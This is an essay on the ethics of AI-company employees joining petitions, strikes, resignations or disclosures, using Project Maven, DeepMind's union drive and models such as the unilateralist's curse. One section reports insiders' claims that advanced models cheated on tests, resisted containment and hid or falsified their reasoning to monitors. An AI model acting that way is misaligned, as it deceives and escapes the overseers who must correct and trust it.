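# The ethics of joining a collective refusal or public disclosure at an AI company

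## Strikes, refusals and disclosures at AI companies

Since at least 2018, employees of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have organised petitions, protests and public warnings about what their employers build and who buys it. Most people who take part in such an action did not begin it. An engineer might receive a letter that three hundred colleagues have already signed, or a call to stop work on Monday. Others have already decided the demand, wording and date, so the engineer can join, decline, or ask for changes, probably too late. An *initiator* is a person who starts a collective action and sets its demand, wording or timing. A *joiner* is an employee who takes part in an action that others have begun.

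In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the Columbia law professor Kate Andrias describes an April 2026 letter in which more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down any Pentagon contract for classified work. They argued that only refusing all classified work could guarantee that Google had no part in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An employee who objected to autonomous weapons but saw no harm in classified logistics had to either sign the letter as written or not sign it. Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon the same month.

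### The acts a colleague may propose

The mildest request is to sign an internal petition to management. At Meta, more than 1,600 workers signed one against a programme that collects data on employees' computer use to train AI models (Bansal, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, 2026). Meta later let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time, a small concession that Bansal connects with the protest.

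A *joint statement* is an open letter or petition that many people sign, and the signers can work for rival companies. It need not reveal any secret. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in March 2026, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, and more than 1,200 from four companies called for a collective slowdown in July.

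In a *collective refusal*, several employees openly decline to do some or all of their work for a shared reason. The narrowest kind covers a single project. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that staff seeking union recognition at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They were also considering a *research strike*, in which staff withhold work that would significantly improve core AI products, such as the assistant Gemini. Users of the existing product would notice little, but the company would lose some of the improvements to the next version. A research strike can put pressure on management to drop a military contract, for example. If the strikers think AI is advancing too fast, it also slows that advance slightly, even if management doesn't give way.

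A full *strike* is a collective stoppage of work meant to win a demand. Colleagues may instead propose to resign together or in quick succession. In 2018, several Google employees resigned over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and thousands signed a petition against it (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Google then let the contract lapse, but nobody can say how much the petition and the resignations each contributed because they happened together.

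*Disclosure* means giving the public, or an outsider such as a regulator, legislator or reporter, information the company has not released. A person can join a disclosure just by confirming what a colleague has already told the outsider.

| Act | What the joiner withholds or reveals | Likely cost to the joiner | Can the joiner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal petition | Reveals an opinion to management | Low, unless managers hold it against signers | Partly: a name can come off, but managers may remember it |
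| Joint statement | Reveals an opinion, and usually a name, to everyone | Low to moderate; future employers can read it too | Hardly, after publication |
| Refusal of one project | Withholds labour on one task | Moderate: a transfer, a poor review, sometimes dismissal | Yes, by taking up the task again |
| Research strike | Withholds improvements to core products | Moderate to high | Yes, though the company does not get the weeks back |
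| Full strike | Withholds all labour | High: wages, and the job itself where the law is weak | Yes, with the same reservation |
| Group resignation | Withholds all future labour and gives up a say inside | High: salary, shares, sometimes a visa | Rarely |
| Disclosure | Reveals what the company has kept back | From nothing, for a source who stays anonymous, to dismissal and a lawsuit | No |

The personal sacrifice an action requires does not indicate whether its effects can be reversed. A worker who joins a strike can lose a month's pay, but the strike can be over by the next month. A source who talks quietly to a reporter may lose nothing, yet no one can take the information back, whatever harm it does to the company or to third parties. People who consider only what they stand to lose will therefore treat some of the most serious decisions as the easiest.

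The categories also overlap, as in the case of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced its classified contract, using sick leave and holiday. She called this a personal sick-out, but she acted alone and, because she was on leave, did not formally refuse to work. In October she resigned and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human". She also published the laboratory's employment contract, a disclosure of a legal document rather than of information about a model.

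### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation in decline can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Managers can learn what is wrong from complaints, but departures show only that something is wrong. Hirschman thought that easy exit weakens voice because the people who care most about quality leave first. When the most attentive parents take their children out of a failing state school, for example, the school loses critics who could have identified its problems. He argued that loyalty discourages people from leaving and gives them a reason to speak up. Critics have answered that loyalty can also keep people silent, that managers often see employees who complain as disloyal, and that exit and voice can work together. Hirschman accepted this last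 point in 1993 after studying East Germany, where mass emigration in 1989 led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

A strike combines exit and voice: strikers withdraw their labour, as people who resign do, but keep their jobs so they can go on arguing. Resigning with a public letter also combines them, and it can prompt those who remain to speak up. Liguori became an organiser after a colleague who was leaving DeepMind for ethical reasons put her in touch with the union drive, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Hirschman's worry still applies, because if the most troubled researchers leave one at a time, the next organiser will find fewer people inside willing to sign anything.

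### What sets these workplaces apart

Andrias argues that engineers who build generative AI have more power than they may realise because they are expensive to hire and train and hard to replace. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, makes the same case for the 1,200 or so staff in DeepMind's London office, on the grounds that the company worries about attrition and has had no layoffs in years. Liguori told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their makers cannot withstand strikes, but she added that no strike was close.

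Current and former Google employees, however, told Nolan that their leverage had shrunk since 2018 because of cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry. Bansal put the number of tech workers laid off between the start of 2025 and June 2026 at close to 400,000. Both accounts can be right, because researchers who train frontier models (the most capable ones) and ordinary software engineers at the same firm sell their labour in different markets. The researchers' leverage may not last. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. The claim that researchers are irreplaceable comes from organisers and sympathetic writers, and no long stoppage at a leading AI laboratory has yet tested it.

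Much of these employees' pay comes as shares or stock options, which Steinhorn gives as one reason unions have been rare in the industry. These grants usually vest, meaning that employees come to own them in stages the longer they stay, and those who leave or lose their jobs forfeit the unvested part. At a company whose value has multiplied, that part can exceed several years' salary. Employees who hold shares also have a financial stake in how outsiders react to a warning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that its shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading on the morning that news broke of its employees' fears about unreleased models. The timing does not prove that the news moved the price, but an employee who backs a public warning risks colleagues' savings as well as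 their own.

A foreign engineer whose visa depends on one employer may have to leave the country if dismissed, so two colleagues who sign the same letter may face very different risks. Bansal reports that the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff at Google's parent company, has asked for protections for workers on visas. Employers may retaliate against staff who take part in a protest or a disclosure. In 2024 Google fired employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

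Secrecy limits what a prospective joiner can know. Liguori was working on electricity grids in London and learned of Nimbus only when those firings made the news, according to her own account, cited by HR NEWS. Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians. With classified contracts, even the engineers who built a system may never find out what a customer does with it. Legal terms can also restrict what employees say. DeepMind's contract had a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbids current and former employees to criticise the company. After Liguori made it public, Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees, and it changed the contracts of new recruits, Clubic reports. The company also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Employees want the clause removed from existing contracts as well.

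Competition weakens a refusal confined to one company. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms early in 2026, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the firm a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks. If one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Executives can use that argument against any demand from their staff. But the same rivalry gives researchers who lose their jobs somewhere else to go, and it is why some joint statements now collect names from several companies.

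Unusually for employers, AI companies themselves call their technology dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's position that week, which was that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI could kill everyone within the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill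 all humans* (2026).

At AI companies, both sides of a safety protest admit the danger but disagree about whether the company is doing enough and who gets to decide. In most industries, the employer would answer that the product is safe. Critics see a contradiction in the companies' position. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* notes that within one fortnight both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed papers to go public. An executive can reply that the company has weighed the same danger with more information than its staff have, and that leaving the field to less careful rivals would make matters worse. An employee who took the job accepting that reasoning may find it hard to say when it stopped being good enough.

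### The Axios report of November 2026

More details of that quarrel became public on 24 November 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. According to the sources, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tests, also makes it better at cheating on them. They also said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning, or written out a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

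Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

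The phrase "many employees" gives no number, the sources are anonymous, some work outside the two companies, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company denied in its answer that staff hold these doubts, and the technical complaints are specific. The report leaves open what a worried employee should be asked to support. A letter against public release would satisfy people who want the models kept in-house, but it would not address the danger that Anthropic's own spokesperson pointed to, and it would fall far short of what people who want training to end are asking for. A disclosure would at least have an audience. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserve to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK.

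### Permission, duty and manner

Suppose one of these employees receives a draft letter with a call for a research strike attached. Whether joining is *permitted* depends on whether it would wrong the employer, who pays for the work and has trusted the employee with secrets; colleagues, who may have to cover for the strikers; or members of the public who rely on the system. Whether joining is *required* is a harder question, because if it is, an employee who stays out does wrong and colleagues may fairly reproach them for it. An engineer with a family and a visa at stake might be entitled to sign but have no duty to.

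Someone who is sure that they must act still has to decide how. They can sign the letter without striking, take a concern to a regulator before a newspaper, or hand over critical systems properly before stopping work. An employee who is right to warn the public that a model can break into computer networks would still be wrong to give a reporter working instructions for doing it.

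## How joining differs from starting

An employee who signs a letter asks for the same thing as the colleague who wrote it, but has usually made a different decision. The writer chose what to ask for and was at first the only person asking. People disagree about whether such differences matter morally.

### Five differences

The plainest difference is that the people who start a collective action control what it demands. In 2018, Google employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking the company to cancel Project Maven at once and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (South Asia Citizens Wire, *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war*, 2018). Joiners who objected only to Maven can fairly say that they backed the best text on offer, but the drafters can't, because they could have written a narrower one.

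The second difference is that joiners and initiators have different information. Whoever starts a protest acts before management has replied and before doubtful colleagues have spoken up. Someone who joins three weeks later can read the reply and ask the people who declined to sign why they declined. But the joiner often has less direct knowledge of the facts. The initiator may have read the contract or run the test, while the joiner has read only the initiator's account.

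Starting a collective action is usually more dangerous than joining one. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that 20,000 Google employees walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and that the finance chief, Ruth Porat, joined them with her team. A company can't easily punish that many people, but two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, later accused Google of retaliating against them, which Google denied. Wired reported that four of the seven organisers had resigned by the time Whittaker left. Joiners have less protection when fewer people take part. Google dismissed 50 people after the 2024 sit-ins over Project Nimbus, and many of them had not taken part, according to a comment article in The Nation (2025). In a statement printed by Fortune (2024), Google said that every one of them was "personally and definitively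 involved in disruptive activity".

The fourth difference is how much one person's action affects the outcome. Nobody can sign a letter until someone writes it, but the initiator's effect can still be overstated. If a dozen teams know about a contract, someone else may well write a letter the following week, in which case the first author has changed the date and wording more than the outcome. Any one joiner is even easier to replace, but management responds to the joiners as a group. How much one more name adds depends on the *threshold*, the number of participants at which the action achieves its aim.

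Initiators lead other people into risk. An organiser who misdescribes a contract or plays down the chance of dismissal wrongs the colleagues who relied on what they were told, regardless of how the action affects the employer. This responsibility has limits, since followers are adults who can ask questions. People who join can also bear it. A respected researcher whose signature draws in fifty more people has led them, even if she didn't write any of the text.

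### First followers, tipping participants and late joiners

The first person to join takes almost as much risk as the initiator while relying on the judgement of just one other person. In return, they can influence what the statement says, because a draft with one name on it is easy to change. Their joining also makes it harder for a manager to treat the complaint as one employee's personal problem rather than a disagreement about the work.

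The pivotal participant is the one who brings the total up to the number needed for the action to take effect. If a team of ten needs six people to keep a training run going, the fifth person to stop work halts it. The fourth may have had the same reasons and run the same risk, but the fifth was the last who could have prevented the stoppage. Usually nobody knows who this person is until afterwards. Knowing beforehand may affect people's judgement. *Pivotal voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) reports that the opportunity to tip a group decision skews the outcome in juries and other votes. An engineer who hears "we only need one more" might ask whether they would want the stoppage if somebody else were deciding it.

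Late joiners have the most evidence and run the least risk, but they often add the least. Someone who signs a letter after management has accepted it risks nothing and may mainly be claiming credit. Late joiners can add more when an action has to last. Strikers who walked out in the first week run short of money, and someone who joins in the fourth week may keep the strike going. Someone who joins a disclosure late reveals no secret but can still correct the public account or make it more credible.

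### Does the order matter?

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that it makes a moral difference. The argument has two premises and three conclusions:

1. Whether a collective action is justified depends on its aim, its methods and its likely effects.
2. The order in which people enter changes none of these.
3. So if the action is justified, the last person to join is as justified as the first.
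4. And if it is wrong, everyone who joins takes part in a wrong, and it is no defence that someone else began.
5. The distinction between initiators and joiners therefore has no moral weight.

Step 4 is hard to fault. An employee who helps to spread a forged document can't excuse it by pointing to the forger. Step 2 is weaker, because the effects of joining can depend on how many people have already joined. The first engineer to refuse may only be moved to another team, while the fiftieth may end the project. The inference in Step 3, from the action as a whole to each person's part in it, is also too quick. A strike may be justified even if the person who called it was reckless in relying on a rumour that happened to be true. Colleagues who joined after seeing proof did not share that recklessness.

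Comparing cases that differ only in who acted first shows how much the distinction between starting and joining still matters. Suppose Ana and Ben work on the same team, have read the same contract, and both refuse to build a feature for tracking protesters. Ana tells their manager at ten o'clock and Ben at eleven. Each would have refused without the other, and they run the same risk. The critic is right about this pair, because swapping the times would make no moral difference.

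Suppose Ana and Ben both carelessly misread a log. Ana writes a letter mistakenly claiming that a model has escaped its test environment, and Ben signs it along with 200 colleagues. Ana and Ben have both done wrong by putting their names to a serious accusation they should have checked, but Ana has also misled the 200 colleagues who trusted her. Since the two had the same evidence and faced the same risk, her extra fault comes from starting the letter, and it would be Ben's if he had written it instead.

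In a third case, Ana gives a reporter a secret safety report, and the reporter won't publish it without a second source. Ben confirms that the report is genuine. Although he acted second, his decision releases the information as much as hers does, so he can't claim that the matter was already out of his hands. If the reporter had three other sources, Ben could make that claim with some justification.

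The critic is therefore right that nobody is excused simply for acting second. What matters is what a person controls, knows and sets in motion. These usually vary with order, and even when all else is equal, the person who starts is responsible for the people they have led.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who act first may also be more likely to be wrong, even if they are as careful as everyone else. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can bring about an outcome alone. The person who does so tends to be the one who most overestimates its value, just as the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

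In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an act. Each estimate equals the true value *V* plus an independent random error, and a person favours the act if their estimate is above zero. When *V* is negative, each person wrongly favours the act with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. The probability that at least one person does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

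Suppose twenty employees know of a dangerous flaw in a model, and any of them could publish it. Publishing would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each employee estimates that value independently, with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An employee wrongly favours publishing if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that all twenty judge correctly is 0.841²⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one wrongly favours publishing is about 97%. If publishing required eleven of them to agree, the harmful publication would go ahead in about one in 15,000 cases.

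| People out of 20 who must favour the act | Chance that enough of them wrongly do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 11 | under 0.01% |

The most favourable estimate decides the outcome, even though none of the twenty is selfish or biased, and this is why the curse matters for someone about to start a disclosure. If others have the same information and have kept quiet, the would-be discloser is probably among the most enthusiastic in the group and should discount their own estimate. In a version of the model where such acts are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only above 1. Alternatively, the discloser can ask how a majority of those in the same position would vote. Requiring a second source, as Ana's reporter wanted to, is a weak safeguard by comparison, because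 with twenty potential sources it lowers the chance of a harmful publication only from 97% to 85%.

An engineer who joins a strike that needs eleven of the twenty is in a much safer position, because overestimating the strike's value does little damage unless ten colleagues make the same mistake. But a very high threshold creates the opposite danger, that a worthwhile strike will fail. Suppose a strike would do good, with a true value of +1, and needs eighteen of the twenty. It fails if three or more people wrongly hold back, which has about a 64% chance of happening. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Someone whose refusal to join could block an action that needs near-unanimity has as much reason to doubt their own judgement as someone about to leak a document.

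A small example occurred at Google in August 2018. While Pichai and the co-founder Sergey Brin were addressing the weekly staff meeting, somebody passed their words to a *New York Times* reporter, who posted them live. An employee stood up and swore at the unknown leaker, and others applauded. A former engineer told Kowitt that the leak had ruined the meeting for good because nobody would say anything interesting there again. Most of the audience may have thought the leak was a bad idea, but one person who disagreed could leak anyway.

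### Objections to the curse

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so following an imagined vote among those officials would have meant keeping quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the solitary acts that turned out well and forget the others, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* draws the opposite lesson from their admission that history may not favour conformity. Including outsiders does justify Ellsberg's leak, but it also lets a would-be leaker choose voters who agree with them.

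Careful reasoning can weaken the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a person's choice to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, so they should ask what everyone else's silence implies. In its example, 15 people each have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and the best strategy is for someone with a favourable impression to publish only about 15% of the time. Few people reason like this in practice. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with participants including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers, in which people usually acted alone too often. Some held back because they were reluctant to bear sole responsibility for a bad result, mainly when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Someone who joins a crowd of thousands is less restrained by that reluctance.

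The model also assumes that everyone who favours the act goes through with it. Employees of AI companies may hold back because of share grants, visas and non-disparagement clauses. If only one in ten of those who favour publication goes ahead, the chance that somebody wrongly publishes falls from 97% to about 27%. Colleagues' silence is then weaker evidence of what they believe, so a would-be discloser has less reason to defer to it.

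Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often contain the damage. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most where disasters are rare but extreme, regulation is weak, and the technology is new, and he expected future AI to meet all three conditions. By this reasoning, an employee who takes a concern to a body that can check it before anything becomes public has less reason to worry about the curse than one who posts it online.

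### When numbers stop protecting

A strike that needs many people guards against error only if their errors are at least partly independent. Bostrom and colleagues say the same about majority voting as a way to reduce bias. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source shared by all twenty, such as a misleading memo they have all read, the chance that eleven or more wrongly favour the harmful act rises from under 0.01% to almost 8%. If all of the error is shared, the twenty in effect judge as one person and the chance is 16%, so the person who starts a disclosure is no more prone to error than the strikers are.

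Employees of one laboratory can make the same mistakes. They attend the same briefings, and many hold shares in the company, which might lead all of them to underrate a danger. Some also sign because others have signed. In such an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices, so later choices add little evidence, and a letter with 400 names may rest on three people's reading of one document. How well the number of signers protects a joiner against error therefore depends on how many of them examined the evidence for themselves.

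### Project Maven by role

The Maven protest had more than one beginning. An organiser using the pseudonym Kim told Tarnoff, a writer and tech worker, that staff from several divisions began objecting in the autumn of 2017. They tried official channels and approached Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, but according to Kim the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed their concerns. The rest of the company found out early in 2018 from a post on its internal social network. Kim describes the post as a group effort, but the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt* reports that other workers attributed an internal post about Maven to the engineer Liz Fong-Jones.

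Nine cloud engineers were the first people known to have refused a task. They would not build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network, because it would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. The work was related to Maven but not part of it. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Google's top technical executive postponed the feature, though another source said the engineers had only narrowed it. The feature wasn't especially difficult, and Google could have found others to build it. Current and former staff nevertheless called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests, so the nine probably achieved more by example than by withholding their labour. Management could also have overruled them, which limited the harm if they were wrong.

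The people who wrote the post then helped to write the letter to Pichai. Kim recalled about a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day. At a staff meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked how employees could object. Brin answered that being able to ask was itself a voice, and five or six hundred more people signed that day. The total eventually approached 5,000. When it was just over 4,000, Bloomberg put it at about 5% of full-time staff. In the worked example, 16% of people wrongly favour a harmful act, so a 5% share could not have shown that the letter was right. It also doesn't show that the other 95% disagreed, since many may never have seen the letter.

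What the signers knew depended on when they signed. A company spokesman said that most signatures came before Google had a chance to explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. That is a fair complaint about early joiners, who all relied on much the same account. But Google's explanation was partly wrong. Greene told staff the contract was worth $9 million. Later reports put it at $15 million, potentially growing to $250 million, and in June she admitted that she had not always had accurate information. Signers who waited for the company's explanation would have been misled by it. Those who joined after the later reports had better grounds than anyone before them.

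In April somebody leaked the letter to the *New York Times*. Those who had already signed had put their names to a message for their chief executive, and the leak turned it into a public campaign. The letter's writers controlled its wording but not what the signers did next, and some joiners became initiators. According to Kim, employees in several offices started their own projects. One group kept a list of people who had resigned, and another made jokes that managers came to use as a gauge of discontent.

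About a dozen employees had resigned or were resigning by May, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). They had joined the campaign rather than started it, but each had to decide alone to leave, and they gave up far more than the signers did. Many wrote down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. One said they were not personally responsible for everything Google did, but felt responsible for escalating a problem when they saw one. An engineer in Ireland, whose own work would have supported later stages of Maven, told Kowitt that the project was "such a betrayal". Google maintained that the software only flagged images for people to review and was meant to save lives.

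On 1 June 2018 Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract. The letter had asked for immediate cancellation, but the contract ran until March 2019. Pichai later played down the effect of the protest, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to people who were actually building AI. If that is accurate, a few specialists influenced the decision more than thousands of signatures did, but a chief executive also has a reason not to admit that petitions work.

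### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In response to the letter's second demand, Google published AI principles in June 2018, promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. These promises were narrower than the demand because they left Google free to do other military work. The company removed them on 4 February 2025 (The Star, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025). *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that Google pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. The 2018 letter's signatories had asked Google to publicise and enforce a policy, but not to consult staff before repealing it, and only the people who drafted the letter were well placed to add that request.

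The classified Pentagon contract of April 2026 allows "any lawful" use of Google's models. It discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, and it could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. The first 580 signers of the protest letter included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web. By early May the letter had about a thousand signers, a fifth of the Maven total.

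Starting a protest at Google had become harder in the meantime. A former engineer told Nolan that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and the internal social network, and a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues didn't know the 2026 letter existed. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla finds that tech workers now win less often, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that staff pressure cannot cancel. Anyone who waits to see the signed text of such a contract before joining may be too late to change it. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, spent two months trying to stop the Pentagon deal before Google signed it. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he wrote after resigning in June that senior managers had insisted the deal would not happen.

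## What colleagues' action shows, and what it does not

An employee who can't read a secret contract may still know that three colleagues have refused to work on it. The refusal is some evidence that the contract is bad, because people seldom risk their jobs for no reason. The evidence is weaker if the three would have been likely to refuse an acceptable contract too, or if they influenced each other's decisions.

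### Three protesters

Suppose an engineer hears that a practice at her company is seriously unsafe and gives the claim a probability of 20%. She estimates that a colleague who knows the practice well would protest with probability 0.3 if it is unsafe and 0.1 if it isn't, since people sometimes misread a log or have a quarrel with a manager. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A protest is three times as likely if the practice is unsafe, so each one multiplies the odds by 3:

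0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 87%. The calculation assumes that the three decided independently. If two of them copied the first, and would have done so whatever they knew, their protests add no evidence. The engineer still sees three protesters, but the odds rise only to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%.

Few people copy that blindly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts* (2001) that followers who would believe anything their leader believed add no weight to the leader's opinion. David Coady objected that people usually choose whom to follow, and that this choice can be informative. If each copier had a 90% chance of joining if the complaint were true and a 70% chance if it were false, the engineer's figure would be about 55%. She can find out which case she is in by asking each protester what they saw for themselves, and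 whether they would have refused if nobody else had.

### Colleagues who stay silent

Protesters are easier to notice than people who know the same facts and carry on working. Suppose ten other colleagues know the practice equally well and independently decide not to protest. If each has a 0.7 probability of staying silent when the practice is unsafe and 0.9 when it isn't, each silent colleague multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by about 0.78. After counting all ten, the engineer's probability that the practice is unsafe falls from 87% to 35%.

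| What the engineer learns | Probability that the practice is seriously unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original claim | 20% |
| Three protest, but two copied blindly | 43% |
| Three protest independently | 87% |
| Three protest independently and ten equally informed colleagues do not | 35% |
| The same, but fear makes everyone a tenth as likely to protest | 85% |

In the last row, fear cuts the chance of protesting to 0.03 if the practice is unsafe and 0.01 if it is safe. A protest still triples the odds that the practice is unsafe, but silence is almost equally likely in both cases, so silence is only weak evidence of safety. A company that punishes protesters therefore can't offer the silence of its other staff as proof that the practice is safe.

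People who leave quietly are no easier to interpret. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement so that he could keep criticising the company. Had he signed, outsiders might have taken him for a contented former employee. Mira Murati left the same year with a diplomatic letter that gave no safety reason. Later reports linked her departure to tension over the speed of development, while OpenAI maintained that she left for personal reasons.

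### Copied opinions and hidden ones

Sensible people can copy one another into a mistake, as Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people decide one after another. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points the right way with probability *p*, greater than a half, and can see what earlier people did but not what evidence they had.

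In this model, the first employee to consider a letter follows her own evidence and signs. The second signs if his evidence agrees with her choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both have signed, the third should sign even if her own evidence is against the letter, because the two signatures outweigh it. The fourth can't infer anything about the third's evidence from her signature, so he is in the same position she was in. He and everyone after him sign too, in an information cascade that began after only two signatures.

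In a long queue, the probability that people settle on the wrong choice approaches (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the queue settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% for one person working alone. If 21 people each voted on their own evidence without seeing the others' votes, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues also stressed that cascades are fragile. Everyone can work out that the crowd's choice rests on little evidence, so one new public fact can reverse it.

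The opposite failure occurs when people hide a concern that most of them share. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People misstate what they think because honesty could hurt them, and each then mistakes the others' silence for agreement with the authorities. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the revolutions in eastern Europe that also led Hirschman to revise his views, Kuran showed how suddenly such a silence can end. Among ten worried employees, for example, one might be willing to speak up alone, and two only after two others have. The next six need three, four, five, six, seven and eight others, and the tenth will never speak. In that case only the first employee speaks, because nobody else will speak after just one other. But if one of the two cautious employees were slightly braver and needed only one other, she would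 speak too, and seven more would follow one by one.

A cascade and a release of hidden opinion look the same to a colleague watching from outside, because in both, one person speaks and many follow. The signatures show how widespread a worry was only in a release of hidden opinion, where the signers had long held it privately before the protest began.

### Milgram's two rebels

Seeing others refuse can also change what a person does without changing what they believe about the facts. The psychologist Stanley Milgram told men from the New Haven area that they were in a study of learning, and ordered them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the baseline condition, 26 of 40 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts, and the other 14 defied the experimenter.

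In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), Milgram placed each participant in a team with two confederates who were secretly working for him. One confederate read out the questions, the other judged the answers, and the participant gave the shocks. At 150 volts the first confederate refused to continue and sat down elsewhere. At 210 volts the second also stopped. The experimenter then told the participant to carry on alone, but 36 of 40 participants defied him. In another condition, both confederates obeyed to the end, and 11 of 40 participants defied the experimenter, close to the baseline.

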